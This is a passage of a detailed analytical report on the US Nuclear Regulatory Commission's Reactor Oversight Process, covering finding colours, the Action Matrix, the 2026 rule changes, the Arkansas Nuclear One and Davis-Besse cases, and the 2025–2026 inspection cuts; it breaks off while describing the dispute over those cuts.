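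Some of the disputes arise because the NRC applies sharp thresholds to uncertain estimates. A finding that adds 0.9 in a million to the estimated yearly chance of core damage is green and one that adds 1.1 in a million is white, although no plant's risk model is precise enough to distinguish them. A licensee near a boundary has good reason to argue over every assumption, because the NRC's response depends on the colour. The NRC made each boundary ten times higher than the last partly to limit false alarms, but this helps only with findings well inside a band.

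Still, licensees and the NRC now argue over stated assumptions, such as the number of days a pump was broken, and outsiders can follow much of the argument. Under the earlier Watch List, a licensee had to persuade senior managers who had no fixed criteria.

### Emergency plans and security

Risk models cannot grade flaws in an emergency plan, because the plan does not prevent core damage and a bad one therefore does not raise the core damage frequency. The likelihood of an accident is also irrelevant to whether the plan would work, since nobody needs it until an accident has happened. The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2026) therefore relies on judgement, guided by tables of examples.

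The NRC sets 16 standards for emergency planning. It gives the most weight to those that directly protect the public, such as the standards for recognizing how serious an emergency is, warning people and advising on evacuation. If a fault would make one of these functions fail in a real emergency, the finding is usually yellow. If the function would still work, but badly or late, the finding is usually white. For a less critical standard, such as planning for recovery after an accident, even a complete failure leads only to a green finding.

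Plants use instrument readings as triggers for declaring each class of emergency. If a trigger is wrong and would not lead staff to declare a general emergency, the most serious class, in a certain kind of accident, the colour of the finding depends on what else would prompt the declaration. The finding is yellow if nothing else would, white if other readings would but too late, and green if they would do so accurately and on time. The tables cannot cover every case, so the NRC tells its analysts to look at similar past findings and consult colleagues before choosing a colour.

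The NRC's *Baseline Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026) provides charts of questions with fixed answers for grading security findings. If a licensee loses track of some nuclear fuel but finds it in an approved storage place within seven days, the finding is green. If the fuel turns up somewhere else, or the search takes longer, the finding is white. If the licensee cannot find it and further searching is unlikely to help, the finding is yellow.

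Another chart covers documents that describe a plant's defences. If someone leaves such a paper on a desk in a part of the outer grounds without controlled access, the finding is green for the first hour and white after that. If the paper is in a drawer, where a passer-by would not notice it, the limit is 96 hours. The limits mainly ensure that two inspectors give the same lapse the same colour, and nobody has calculated that the risk of sabotage jumps after 96 hours.

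The NRC can also change which colours findings receive by rewriting these criteria. Until August 2026, a worker radiation finding could be graded worse than green if the lapse created a substantial potential for overexposure or compromised the licensee's ability to measure workers' doses. Under the NRC's *Change Notice 26-035* (2026), either one now shows only that a deficiency is more than minor. A drop in white findings in this area after August could therefore reflect the new criteria rather than safer work.

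The NRC has a general method based on qualitative criteria for findings that its usual risk tools cannot easily measure. Managers could use such a method to get whatever answer they wanted, so the NRC's *Significance Determination Process Using Qualitative Criteria* forbids using it merely because another method's result seems too high or too low. In that case the finding keeps its colour, and managers who want a different agency response have to seek an explicit exception.

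### Why almost everything is green

Most indicators are green at most plants because the NRC set the first threshold so that 95 per cent of plants would fall below it. Since then, plants have improved, but the thresholds have largely stayed the same. According to King, the average number of shutdowns a year since 2020 is about half what it was in the ROP's first five years. Inspection findings worse than green have also fallen, averaging about 70 per cent fewer a year since 2015 than between 2000 and 2014.

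Some of the drop in findings reflects real progress. The NRC separately counts events that brought a plant measurably closer to core damage, using criteria that have changed little since 2000, and the yearly number has fallen by about 60 per cent. But King attributes part of the drop to revised security thresholds, and much of it to plant changes that made any single equipment failure less dangerous. If a licensee installs a spare pump, every later mistake with the original pump adds less risk and may get a lower colour. The colours are a sensible measure of danger to the public but a misleading measure of how carefully people work, because a plant could receive fewer white findings even if its staff made as many mistakes as before.

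Because nearly everything is green, the colours show little about which of two good plants is better or whether a good plant is getting worse. In 2025 NRC staff set out to replace the indicators with a broader set, which would have let them cut inspections of anything the new indicators already measured. The industry pointed out that the NRC already had access to plant data that could guide its inspections, and the staff soon dropped the idea, concluding that a complete rewrite would not bring the benefits they had expected. They planned instead to review the existing indicators one by one, starting in January 2026.

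The NRC responds to the criticism that its indicators are saturated by saying it never meant them to work alone. It designed them to sample performance, with inspections covering the rest, and it expected a few serious events to occur with little or no warning from the indicators. Indicators that rarely signal a problem can still be useful. But this defence depends on inspectors finding what the indicators miss, and the NRC is now cutting baseline inspection hours without having replaced the indicators.

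### Incentives to manage the number

A licensee that calculates its own grade has an interest in the result. The main danger is that people will change how they run the plant to protect its grade. Outright falsification is less of a worry, since shutdowns are hard to hide and King considers the data on them objective and generally not open to interpretation.

Soon after the ROP began, some industry representatives objected to counting shutdowns that operators start by hand. An operator who sees something wrong and stops the reactor early is doing the safe thing, but the indicator counts this the same as an automatic shutdown. The pressure to avoid a shutdown is greatest at a plant that has already had three in the past year, where one more would probably turn the indicator white. An operator who knows this might wait a few minutes to see whether the trouble passes.

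The NRC (2002) reported on a six-month trial of changes to the shutdown indicators, but the main one still counts manual and automatic shutdowns alike. One argument for counting both is that operators could otherwise keep the count low by stopping the reactor by hand just before the automatic system did, and the indicator would miss real problems. Operators also have a reason not to delay, because a separate indicator counts shutdowns with complications, so a delay that leads to a harder shutdown may count against the plant twice. When the NRC tested that indicator on past shutdowns that had been serious enough to attract special attention, it identified every one for which there was enough information. None of this shows how often operators have hesitated to shut down a reactor because of the count, since a plant's records would seldom reveal it.

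The NRC handles emergency drills more cleverly. Licensees review their own drills, which would normally tempt them to overlook mistakes. If staff perform badly in a drill and the licensee's review catches it, the NRC does not treat the poor performance as a deficiency. If the review misses the mistake, or the licensee is slow to correct it, the NRC can issue a finding for that failure. The drill indicator still counts the poor performance, so admitting a mistake has a downside, but hiding it can have worse consequences.

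## The Action Matrix: how worse grades bring a stronger response

A reactor's column in the Action Matrix determines which extra inspections it gets and what level of official meets its managers. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), a chapter of the agency's inspection manual, contains the current table, issued on 14 May 2026.

| Column | Grades that put a plant there | Inspection | Who meets the licensee |
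|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | All green, apart from any white findings that the licensee identified itself | Baseline only | No special meeting |
| 2. Regulatory response | Any other white grade | Baseline, plus a review of the licensee's analysis of the causes | A branch chief or division director |
| 3. Degraded performance | One yellow | Baseline, plus a check of how far the problem extends | The head of the NRC's regional office |
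| 4. Multiple/repetitive degraded cornerstone | Two or more yellows, or one red | Baseline, plus an inspection of the plant's problems as a whole | The executive director for operations and, separately, the commissioners |
| 5. Unacceptable performance | No set combination | Inspections to decide whether the plant can restart | The executive director and, separately, the commissioners |

### What happens in each column

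In Column 1 the licensee corrects its own faults. If its staff discover a problem that the NRC then grades white, the licensee must still find the cause, and inspectors check its analysis during their routine work.

In Column 2 the licensee also analyses the cause, but the NRC sends inspectors specifically to review the analysis and the planned repairs. If several white grades fall under the same cornerstone, the licensee must also look for a common cause. A middle manager from the regional office then discusses the results with the licensee, sometimes just by phone. The plant returns to Column 1 once the inspectors are satisfied.

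A yellow grade brings a broader inspection. In Column 3 the inspectors check for themselves whether the same problem exists elsewhere in the plant. The licensee has to consider whether its safety culture, meaning the attitudes of its staff and managers towards safety, contributed to the problem. If the licensee fails to recognize that it did, the NRC may ask for an independent assessment. The head of the regional office normally meets the licensee in public. A plant leaves Column 3 by passing the inspection, but if it is still there after three years, the commissioners may call its managers to a meeting.

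In Column 4, the NRC assesses the plant's safety culture itself and expects the licensee to have outsiders assess it too. The licensee's managers normally meet the commissioners within six months. The NRC also writes a confirmatory action letter listing the improvements the licensee has promised. The plant stays in Column 4 until inspectors have verified those improvements, even if it has passed the inspection and no bad grades remain open. For up to two years after that, the regional office can continue some of the extra oversight, including up to 200 hours of inspection.

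The NRC puts a plant in Column 5 when it no longer has reasonable assurance that the licensee can or will protect the public, not because of any combination of colours. One example in the manual is a loss of confidence that the licensee can run the plant within its approved design, which was the problem at Millstone. The NRC must order a plant in Column 5 to shut down.

Plants that are already shut because of poor performance can go into a separate process outside the table. Four conditions must hold:

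- The plant is in Column 4 or 5, or has had a significant accident or other event.
- It has shut down, or its licensee has promised to shut it down, to deal with the problems.
- An NRC order or other formal hold is in effect.
- NRC managers decide that the process is appropriate.

A licensee that shuts down a plant voluntarily may therefore stay in Column 4. In the separate process, a panel of NRC officials oversees the plant, and inspectors work through a checklist of restart conditions. The head of the regional office then authorizes the restart in a letter, sometimes with the commissioners' approval. The panel also decides when the plant returns to the ordinary Action Matrix.

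### When a colour starts and stops counting

A finding enters the table only when its colour is final, but the NRC then backdates it to the start of the quarter in which inspectors presented the problem to the licensee. For example, suppose a plant has a yellow finding that the NRC closes in February. In March inspectors tell the licensee about another problem, and in June the NRC grades it yellow too. Both findings count for the first quarter, so the plant goes into Column 4 even though the NRC closed the first finding four months earlier.

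A licensee cannot get out of a column by waiting. If a white indicator returns to green before the supplemental inspection is complete, the NRC replaces it with a white finding. A colour stays in effect during an appeal. Until 2023, a finding had to count in the Action Matrix for at least four quarters, but now it can stop counting as soon as the plant passes the inspection.

The NRC makes an exception for old design faults that a licensee finds by voluntarily searching its engineering records. Such a fault does not add to the plant's other grades if routine checks would probably have missed it, the licensee corrects it promptly, and it does not reflect how the plant works today. Inspectors still review the repair. Without this exception, licensees would have a reason not to search their records.

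### The looser thresholds of 2026

Until 2026 a plant also went into Column 3 if it had three white grades in the same broad area, such as reactor safety. In *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, Mirela Gavrilas (2025), then the NRC's executive director for operations, proposed ending this rule. She argued that a white grade means low to moderate risk and should bring only a response that fits that risk, and noted that no plant had reached Column 3 through accumulated white grades since 2015. She also proposed leaving white findings out of the table if the licensee had identified the problem, to reward licensees for looking for problems. The NRC commissioners approved both changes in January 2026.

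A plant with six white grades is now in the same column as a plant with one. This is hard to reconcile with how the colours are calculated. Five white findings that each added 5 in a million to the yearly chance of core damage would together add about 25 in a million, and a single fault that added as much would be yellow. Gavrilas acknowledged that a plant might stay in Column 2 for too long, but said that inspectors already do more in Column 2 when there are several white grades, and that the NRC could depart from the table if necessary.

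One commissioner, Marzano, voted against ending the rule and called the decision premature in *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045*. He argued that if white findings identified by licensees no longer counted, there would be fewer to add up, and three of them might then be good evidence that a plant was in trouble. He wanted the NRC to work out the combined effect of all its planned changes first. His argument is the stronger one. If no plant had reached Column 3 this way in a decade, the rule put little burden on the industry, and ending it saved little inspection time while removing a protection against a slow decline.

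The case for crediting licensees that identify a problem themselves is stronger. Gavrilas estimated that about 20 per cent of white findings between 2015 and 2024 would have qualified for the credit, although it was not always clear from old inspection reports who had found the fault. She also expected licensees to challenge the NRC over who deserved it.

### Arkansas Nuclear One, 2013 to 2018

On 31 March 2013, workers at Arkansas Nuclear One, a two-reactor plant run by Entergy, were moving a 525-ton stator (the stationary part of a generator) out of the turbine building. A temporary lifting rig collapsed and the stator fell, killing one person and injuring eight, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Issues Inspection Findings to Ark. Nuclear Following Heavy Handling Accident* (2014). The fall affected safety equipment for both reactors.

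NRC inspectors traced the accident to a failure to follow a procedure. In March 2014 the agency issued a preliminary red finding for Unit 1 and a preliminary yellow for Unit 2. A red would have put Unit 1 straight into Column 4. But on 23 June 2014, almost 15 months after the accident, the NRC made both findings yellow. Both units moved from Column 1 to Column 3, as Talk Business & Politics' *Feds say Entergy's Arkansas nuclear reactors need more oversight* reported.

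By then the NRC was also looking at the plant's flood protection. Some seals had degraded, and water could have entered the auxiliary buildings and the vaults that held fuel for the emergency diesel generators in a flood worse than any in the area's weather records. Entergy put its case to the NRC at a regulatory conference on 28 October 2014. The NRC (2015) announced in January that it had rated the violations yellow. By then Entergy had replaced the seals and installed new barriers.

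Each unit now had two yellow findings, one for the falling stator under initiating events and one for the flood barriers under mitigating systems. On 4 March 2015 the NRC moved both units to Column 4. The reactors kept running, and at a quarterly review that July the NRC decided that continued operation was acceptable and that the plant should stay in Column 4.

In early 2016 the NRC inspected the plant's performance, programmes and processes. Dricks (2016), an agency spokesman, called the inspection a "rigorous, independent, diagnostic assessment". The plant left Column 4 in 2018, about three years after entering it and five years after the accident.

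The case shows why adding grades together is useful. A dropped generator part and leaky flood barriers have little in common as engineering problems, and either one alone would have led to a Column 3 inspection. Together they led the NRC to examine how Entergy ran the whole plant. But the flood finding covered failures in the barriers' design and construction as well as their upkeep, so Arkansas Nuclear One had been in Column 1 while its flood protection was inadequate.

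### Departures from the table

Sometimes the response set by the Action Matrix does not suit the case, for example because the NRC's grading methods were not designed for the type of finding involved. The NRC can then approve a deviation, which makes the response stronger or weaker. The regional office writes a memorandum that describes the plant's problems, the required response, the proposed alternative and the reasons for it. The executive director for operations must approve the deviation and inform the commissioners, and the NRC then publishes the memorandum. NRC staff must also consider whether the case reveals a fault in the rules.

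A deviation cannot change the plant's column. Officials can use one to treat a plant more gently, but the public will still see the plant in Column 3 or 4, along with a signed explanation of why the NRC is doing less than usual.

The table already gives the NRC some discretion, which it can use without a deviation. In Column 4, the only regulatory action the NRC must take is to issue a confirmatory action letter. It may also demand information, issue an order or shut down the plant, and its managers are supposed to consider these steps whenever they learn something significant about the plant. The table therefore sets the response to minor problems fairly closely but leaves the most serious decisions to the NRC's judgement.

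### Patterns that cut across the cornerstones

A plant can be in Column 1 even if many of its green findings have the same root cause, such as staff skipping steps in procedures. The NRC looks for such patterns using the three headings under which inspectors record contributing causes.

Twice a year the regional office counts each site's findings over the previous 12 months. Twenty findings under human performance, or 12 under finding and fixing problems, make a "cross-cutting theme". For people's freedom to raise concerns, one finding is enough if it affected more than one person, and so is a formal NRC letter about a chilled work environment. If a theme appears in three assessments in a row, or four for freedom to raise concerns, the NRC normally opens a "cross-cutting issue". It can then ask the licensee for a written response, a meeting or an assessment of its safety culture. If the problem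 persists, senior NRC officials may meet the company's board of directors, but none of this moves the plant to another column of the Action Matrix.

The thresholds are very high. Seabrook's inspection report for the third quarter of 2026 had three findings. At that rate the plant would have 12 in a year, too few for a human performance theme even if human performance were the cause of every one.

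Before 2015 the NRC sorted findings by more detailed causes, and four findings with the same cause made a theme. Its staff later applied this old threshold to the findings since 2015 and counted 89 themes, compared with 18 under the thresholds in force. Only two had become cross-cutting issues. Half of the 89 lasted for a single assessment, which the staff took as evidence that licensees were correcting the problems without being pushed.

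However, Gavrilas also cited an NRC review which found that plants with a theme were at least twice as likely as others to leave Column 1 within the next year, and nearly twice as likely to have an event that brought them closer to core damage. This is a correlation, and a theme may be only a symptom of whatever goes wrong later, but it still gives the NRC a useful warning before the colours change. By policy the NRC takes no regulatory action on such patterns alone, which is probably too cautious. In January 2026 the commissioners told the staff to reconsider the thresholds or propose another objective test.

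### Special inspections and the Dresden battery

After an unusual event, the NRC can send a special inspection team without waiting for a colour grade. It did so in October 2026 at Dresden, a two-reactor plant in Illinois run by Constellation Energy. During maintenance, a corroded connection broke on a battery in a backup power system that supports equipment for shutting the reactor down safely. Newsroom America's *NRC Launches Special Inspection at Dresden Nuclear Power Plant* (2026) reports that the agency sent the team because the plant's routine checks had missed the damage and because other nuclear plants had had similar battery problems.

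Dresden's record gave no reason for extra attention. In April the NRC (2026) had announced that the plant operated safely throughout 2025. The corrosion did not harm anyone, and the NRC sent only two inspectors. They were to find out how the damage happened, whether the plant's own inspections should have caught it sooner, how the plant responded and whether other plants could have the same problem. The Action Matrix does not help answer the last question, because it covers each plant separately.

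The NRC did not name the other plants, but the year before it had investigated battery trouble at Quad Cities, another Constellation plant in Illinois. According to the NRC, a degraded battery at Unit 2 caused Unit 1 to shut down unexpectedly, and the same battery later caught fire briefly. The shutdown happened on 19 May 2025, and the NRC's *Quad Cities Nuclear Power Station* gives 2 June as the date the team went in. The NRC completed the inspection eight months later, on 4 February 2026. A special inspection can start quickly but take months to finish. The NRC enters the colour of any resulting finding in the table, as it does for other findings.

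### Fixed rules or discretion

The NRC's *Technical Basis for Assessment* (2023) explains that the designers wanted objective conclusions, predictable responses and clear communication with the public. A licensee can now work out in advance how the agency will respond to a second yellow finding. Senior managers, who used to draw up the Watch List, now meet once a year to check that the agency's response to each troubled plant was adequate.

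Publication makes the table harder to ignore. The NRC website shows each reactor's column and the reasons for it, so local residents and journalists can ask why a plant is in Column 3 and what the agency is doing there. On security matters, the NRC reveals only that a plant has a grade worse than green.

The NRC can still soften the whole table by rewriting it, as it did in 2026. That change was made fairly openly, since the staff's paper listed the drawbacks of each change and Marzano's objection is on the public record. Future changes may get less scrutiny. The commissioners have told the staff to revise the agency's procedures after the current overhaul of the ROP is settled, so that the staff need only inform them of changes that now require their approval. In a published vote, one commissioner argued that it was time to trust the staff to maintain the ROP on its own.

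The table's main weakness is that it responds to what has already gone wrong. Gavrilas's staff reviewed the 84 findings worse than green from 2015 to 2024. About 65 per cent had become evident without anyone looking for them or came from inspections after events, follow-up of licensees' own reports or residents' yearly checks on how plants fix problems. The rest came from NRC inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety. The delay in settling colours slows the response further, as it did in Arkansas. But the table does not limit the NRC's legal power to act sooner if a plant is dangerous.

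Fixed consequences also raise the stakes in disputes over a colour. For Unit 1 at Arkansas Nuclear One, a red grade called for an inspection of the whole organization, while a yellow grade called for a narrower one. A regulator with complete discretion would face fewer such disputes, because no single grade would matter so much. It would also find it easier to do nothing, as the NRC did for years with plants that belonged on the Watch List. The table works well when a regulator knows about a problem and hesitates to act, but it cannot help when nobody has found the problem, as with the flood barriers in Arkansas before 2014.

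## What the record shows about whether the system works

The worst hidden fault since the ROP began came to light in March 2002 at Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy's plant in Ohio. Boric acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. GAO called it the most serious safety issue at a US nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. The NRC had given the plant only green grades under the ROP.

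### How the acid got through the lid

The cooling water in a reactor like Davis-Besse's contains boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction. Water that leaks out usually flashes to steam and leaves dry crystals, which do little harm. If the acid stays wet, it can eat through carbon steel at up to four inches a year. The lid at Davis-Besse was carbon steel more than six inches thick, with 69 metal tubes running through it for the control rods. Several tubes cracked, water seeped out, and the acid corroded the steel for at least four years.

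By 2002 it had reached the stainless-steel lining, which was three-sixteenths of an inch thick. The lining was holding back the reactor's full pressure, which it was not designed to do, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the vessel, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC preliminarily estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

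Workers found the hole partly by luck. In August 2001, after similar tubes cracked at another plant, the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its refuelling stop at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down, but then agreed to let it run until mid-February. Workers were repairing a cracked tube when it tipped to one side, which could not have happened if solid steel had still surrounded it.

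### What the inspectors had seen

The signs had been building up since 1998.

| Sign | Before | From 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained leak of cooling water | 0.06 gallons a minute or less | Up to 0.8, then 0.15 to 0.25 after a repair in 1999 |
| Cleaning boric acid off the air coolers in the containment building | Seldom | 28 times by May 2001 |
| Changing the filters on the radiation monitors | Monthly | Every week or two, and at times daily |

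A faulty valve caused most of the leak, but after its repair in 1999 the leak stayed at more than twice its original rate. The NRC did not pursue the difference because the licence allowed one gallon a minute. In May 1999 the filters began to collect rust, and a laboratory concluded that the rust probably came from a very small steam leak.

During refuelling in spring 2000, workers reported red-brown deposits on the reactor lid. The senior resident inspector knew they had found boric acid there, but he remembered it as white crystals and thought little of it. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002), he did not look into it or tell his supervisor. He trusted FirstEnergy to deal with it. The year before, after acid dissolved some of the nuts on a valve, he had reviewed the company's corrosion programme favourably.

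The acid's red-brown colour should have alarmed everyone, because it is a sign of corroding steel. FirstEnergy had taught its staff this after the trouble with the valve. In May 2001, while the hole in the lid was growing, one of its engineers put "May your boric acid always be white!" on the last slide of an industry workshop talk about the lessons from the valve.

FirstEnergy had put off cutting larger inspection openings above the lid at least 11 times. Its engineering staff shrank from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001. In 2000, to keep to the restart schedule, it removed the cleaning equipment after one day, while there was still acid on the lid. Its own auditors then praised the "aggressive cleaning" without looking at the lid.

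### Why the grades stayed green

The leak was well under the licence limit, so the indicator for it was green. Inspectors had described the leak and its symptoms in five consecutive reports in 1999, but from April 2000 new rules limited their reports to issues that were more than minor, and they stopped mentioning the leak and its symptoms. In early 2001 a team assessed FirstEnergy's programme for finding and fixing problems. The team saw a one-line summary of the deposits on the lid, did not select it for review, and gave the programme a good report.

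Information also got lost inside the NRC. One regional supervisor noted the symptoms in his logbook for about three years and said he raised most such issues at daily meetings, but senior managers remembered little of this. Another supervisor, whose staff oversaw the inspection of the lid in 2000, told the NRC's inspector general he had not known about the leaks.

Davis-Besse's good reputation also reduced the scrutiny it received. The regional office had unfilled posts and was busy with troubled plants, so in 1999 it spent far fewer inspection hours at Davis-Besse than at comparable plants. Lochbaum's *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process* (UCS, 2011) describes a loop in which fewer inspections produced fewer findings, which confirmed the plant's reputation and justified inspecting it less. The loop began under the system that preceded the ROP. In principle, the ROP's baseline inspections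 limit this effect, but two years of them did not reveal the hole.

### What the reviews concluded and changed

The NRC's task force judged that the damage had been preventable. The agency and the industry had known for years that the tubes could crack and that boric acid could corrode steel. In 1993 they agreed that routine checks would catch a leak long before it did serious harm, but the NRC never verified that plants were doing those checks well. GAO reported that the inspector general put much of the blame on poor communication among headquarters, the regional office and the site.

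The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The NRC required more extensive examinations of reactor lids and trained its inspectors to recognize the effects of boric acid. Today's rules for resident inspectors' rounds would also have helped, because they set a trigger of a tenth of a gallon a minute, and Davis-Besse's leak was above that for most of the three years before the shutdown. The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million.

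GAO thought these steps made another corroded lid unlikely but left the NRC vulnerable to other unexpected problems. It asked for a way to spot early decline at a plant and for clear guidance on when to shut one down. When deciding whether to shut down Davis-Besse, NRC staff had used guidance written for licence changes and relied on a risk estimate that exceeded what the agency normally accepts, even though the estimate was too low.

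The NRC rejected both recommendations. It said that its guidance on shutdowns was sufficient, and that involving itself in the parts of a company's operations that might give early warning would amount to managing the plant. GAO replied that it wanted the NRC to analyse data, not to manage plants. The NRC's later work supports GAO's position, because it found that cross-cutting themes gave some warning before a plant left Column 1.

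### Where plants have stood since 2000

In an average quarter of the ROP's first decade, 80 reactors were in Column 1, 17 in Column 2, four in Column 3 and two in Column 4. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (Nuclear Energy Institute, 2020) reports that about 75 per cent of reactors were in Column 1 in the first year and that all of them were at the end of 2019.

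In *Reactor Performance* (2024), the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear averaged each reactor's column from the end of 2000 to the end of 2023. The fleet average was 1.22. Fort Calhoun in Nebraska had the worst record, at 2.28, and Davis-Besse averaged 1.76. Most reactors averaged close to 1, so a small group accounted for much of the NRC's extra work.

A long run in Column 1 has not reliably predicted later performance. UCS listed ten reactors that stayed in Column 1 throughout the first decade. By 2023, two of them, Pilgrim in Massachusetts and Unit 2 at Arkansas Nuclear One, had fallen into the worst dozen on Beyond Nuclear's list of 106 reactors. At least in Arkansas, part of the trouble was flood protection that had been inadequate even while the reactor was getting good grades.

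The best evidence that the system can get a plant to improve comes from Palo Verde, a three-reactor plant in Arizona. When its grades began to slip, the owner blamed isolated events and statistical flukes. The NRC sent more inspectors, who found more problems, and the plant's grades fell further. The owner then replaced the senior managers, and the new team reversed the decline. Lochbaum, who was scathing about Davis-Besse, called this the ROP at its best. Even so, all three reactors spent more than four years of the decade outside Column 1.

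Lochbaum also suspected that the number of available inspectors influenced the grades. Each of the NRC's four regions had five or six reactors outside Column 1 in an average quarter, about as many as he thought a region could handle. NRC insiders had told him that managers changed a yellow finding to green because they had no inspectors to spare. The regional totals are weak evidence, because they come to between 19 and 25 per cent of each region's reactors, as one would expect if plants everywhere were about equally likely to have problems. The insiders' stories are more troubling, but they are anonymous, and Lochbaum himself called his evidence circumstantial and anecdotal.

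### What made reactors safer

Some of the improvement is certainly real. US reactors had 285 unplanned shutdowns in 1988 and 48 in 2019. NEI also reports that the average estimated core damage frequency has fallen tenfold since the early 1990s. Better risk models explain part of that drop, so NEI ran the NRC's current models of six types of reactor with both old and recent data on equipment failures and accident-starting events. With the recent data, the estimated risk was lower by a factor of between 2.7 and 6.8.

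The ROP's contribution to this improvement is harder to determine. Unplanned shutdowns had already fallen from 285 to 100 by 1999, the year before the ROP began, and they fell by only 52 more over the next twenty years. The ROP therefore could not have started the improvement, though it may have helped sustain it.

NEI gives some of the credit to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry's chief executives set up after Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams that include staff from other companies to evaluate each plant, and it keeps their reports confidential. Its reviewers are the owner's peers and can press for excellence, while the NRC can demand only that a plant meet NRC requirements. The timing fits INPO better than the ROP. But the NRC also stationed residents at every plant in those years, and both organizations covered the whole industry, so no plants lacked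 either one and could serve as a comparison. Peer review can also miss problems. At Davis-Besse, some outside reviewers noted the long history of leaks but failed to connect it with the other symptoms.

Financial incentives may also have improved safety. A reactor earns nothing during an unexpected shutdown, so better maintenance paid for itself while making plants safer. The typical US plant was available to produce only 63 per cent of its potential output in 1980, but 91 per cent by 2000.

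The economist Catherine Hausman examined part of this explanation in a 2014 study. Around the turn of the century, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power on the open market. Some people feared that the new owners would neglect safety for profit. Hausman compared changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not. Safety did not get worse after the sales and improved on some measures, and the reactors produced more electricity. Because the NRC oversaw both groups, its rules cannot easily explain a difference between them.

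Her result suggests that profit and safety often go together, but Davis-Besse shows that they can conflict. A company loses money at once when a pump fails and stops the reactor, but it can keep making money for years while acid eats through a reactor lid that nobody has cleaned. An outside inspector is most useful for faults that don't immediately lose the company money, which are also the hardest to count.

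### Why fewer findings can mislead

Inspectors can record only what they notice:

recorded findings = actual faults × chance of noticing each fault

Suppose a plant has 100 faults in a year and inspectors notice 60 per cent of them. Findings could fall from 60 to 43 because the number of faults fell to about 72, or because there were still 100 faults and inspectors noticed only 43 per cent of them.

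| | Actual faults | Chance of noticing | Recorded findings | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| The plant gets safer | 72 | 60% | 43 | 29 |
| Inspectors notice less | 100 | 43% | 43 | 57 |

The inspection reports would show the same improvement in both cases, but the plant in the last row is as faulty as before and has nearly twice as many undiscovered faults as the safer plant.

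NRC inspectors varied considerably in how likely they were to detect violations, according to a study the economist Jonathan Feinstein published in 1989. He jointly estimated how likely plants were to break the rules and how likely inspectors were to detect it. The idea is that if one inspector keeps reporting more violations than another at similar plants, the difference probably lies with the inspectors.

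The NRC's regions have differed in a similar way. According to King, the gap between them in green findings peaked in 2013, when GAO urged the agency to analyse its regional differences. The NRC responded with guidance and training on which issues were worth recording. From 2015 the number of green findings fell and the gap between regions narrowed. At least part of that fall was not caused by changes at the plants. Since the regions had similar shares of reactors outside Column 1 in the first decade, they probably disagreed mostly about small problems, where inspectors have the most room for judgement.

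Findings hit a low in 2020, when the pandemic kept inspectors from working normally, and rose again from 2021 to 2024. The low probably reflects the disruption to inspections, rather than plants becoming much safer for one year.

Measures that depend less on inspectors are one way around this problem. Findings that came to light without an inspector looking for them, usually because something broke, have fallen by 25 to 50 per cent in twenty years, while the number inspectors discovered themselves varied far more. Unplanned shutdowns and events that brought a plant closer to core damage have also fallen, and those counts don't depend much on inspectors' judgement either. Together these figures are good evidence that everyday failures have become rarer, but much weaker evidence about hidden damage. The hole at Davis-Besse caused no shutdown or failure that would have appeared in any of these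 counts until the tube tipped over in 2002.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The ROP began with about 2,165 hours of baseline inspection a year at a typical site, and by 2025 the figure had barely changed. The NRC then cut it in two steps. The first, in July 2025, did not need a vote. Each inspection procedure sets a range for how many items to check, and the staff told inspectors to check the minimum instead of aiming for a number inside the range, as they normally had.

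The second step lowered some of the ranges and merged or dropped whole procedures. In fire protection, for example, inspectors used to check 16 to 24 areas. After July 2025 they needed to check only 16, and King's proposal reduced the minimum to 12. He set out the combined effect of both steps for a two-reactor site.

| Area | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
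| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem-fixing, indicators and follow-up of events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The commissioners approved the plan on 25 March 2026 with two changes. King had wanted to abolish the team inspection of how licensees find and fix their problems. The commissioners kept it, but cut the team from four people to two and its visits from every two years to every three. King had also proposed replacing the existing engineering inspections, which averaged 280 hours a year, with one of 175 hours every year. The commissioners decided to hold it every three years instead, which averages about 58 hours a year, almost 80 per cent less than the existing average. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, attributes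 this change to the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, who argued that other inspections could sample engineering work when necessary.

Each site keeps at least two residents, but their own baseline inspections shrink by 232 hours a year. They will use some of the freed time to help with engineering, emergency planning, security and operator training, which regional specialists used to cover. They will also fill gaps when a plant needs extra inspection, because King expects the regional offices to have fewer people to send. The commissioners ordered new training for residents and told the staff to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work.

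On 3 April the commissioners also approved changes to security inspections that will use about half the previous resources, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). Two new annual inspections replace eight of the eleven old procedures. Licensees can now choose to write the scenarios for the mock attacks that test their guards, using targets and methods of attack that the NRC selects. After the current three-year cycle, the NRC will watch an exercise that the licensee runs. Licensees have some reason to make the scenarios easier, so the rigor of the tests will depend heavily on how closely the NRC reviews them.

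### The dispute over the cuts

Congress and the White House had told the NRC to make its oversight more efficient, but the agency also defended the cuts on their merits. It argued mainly that plants had improved greatly while inspection hours had barely changed. In the NRC's announcement of the decision, Nieh said the changes "right-size our oversight program" (NRC, 2026). Another official, Jeremy Groom, told staff that inspecting security, radiation protection and emergency preparedness took a lot of time and did not "yield a lot of findings," because licensees now managed these areas well.

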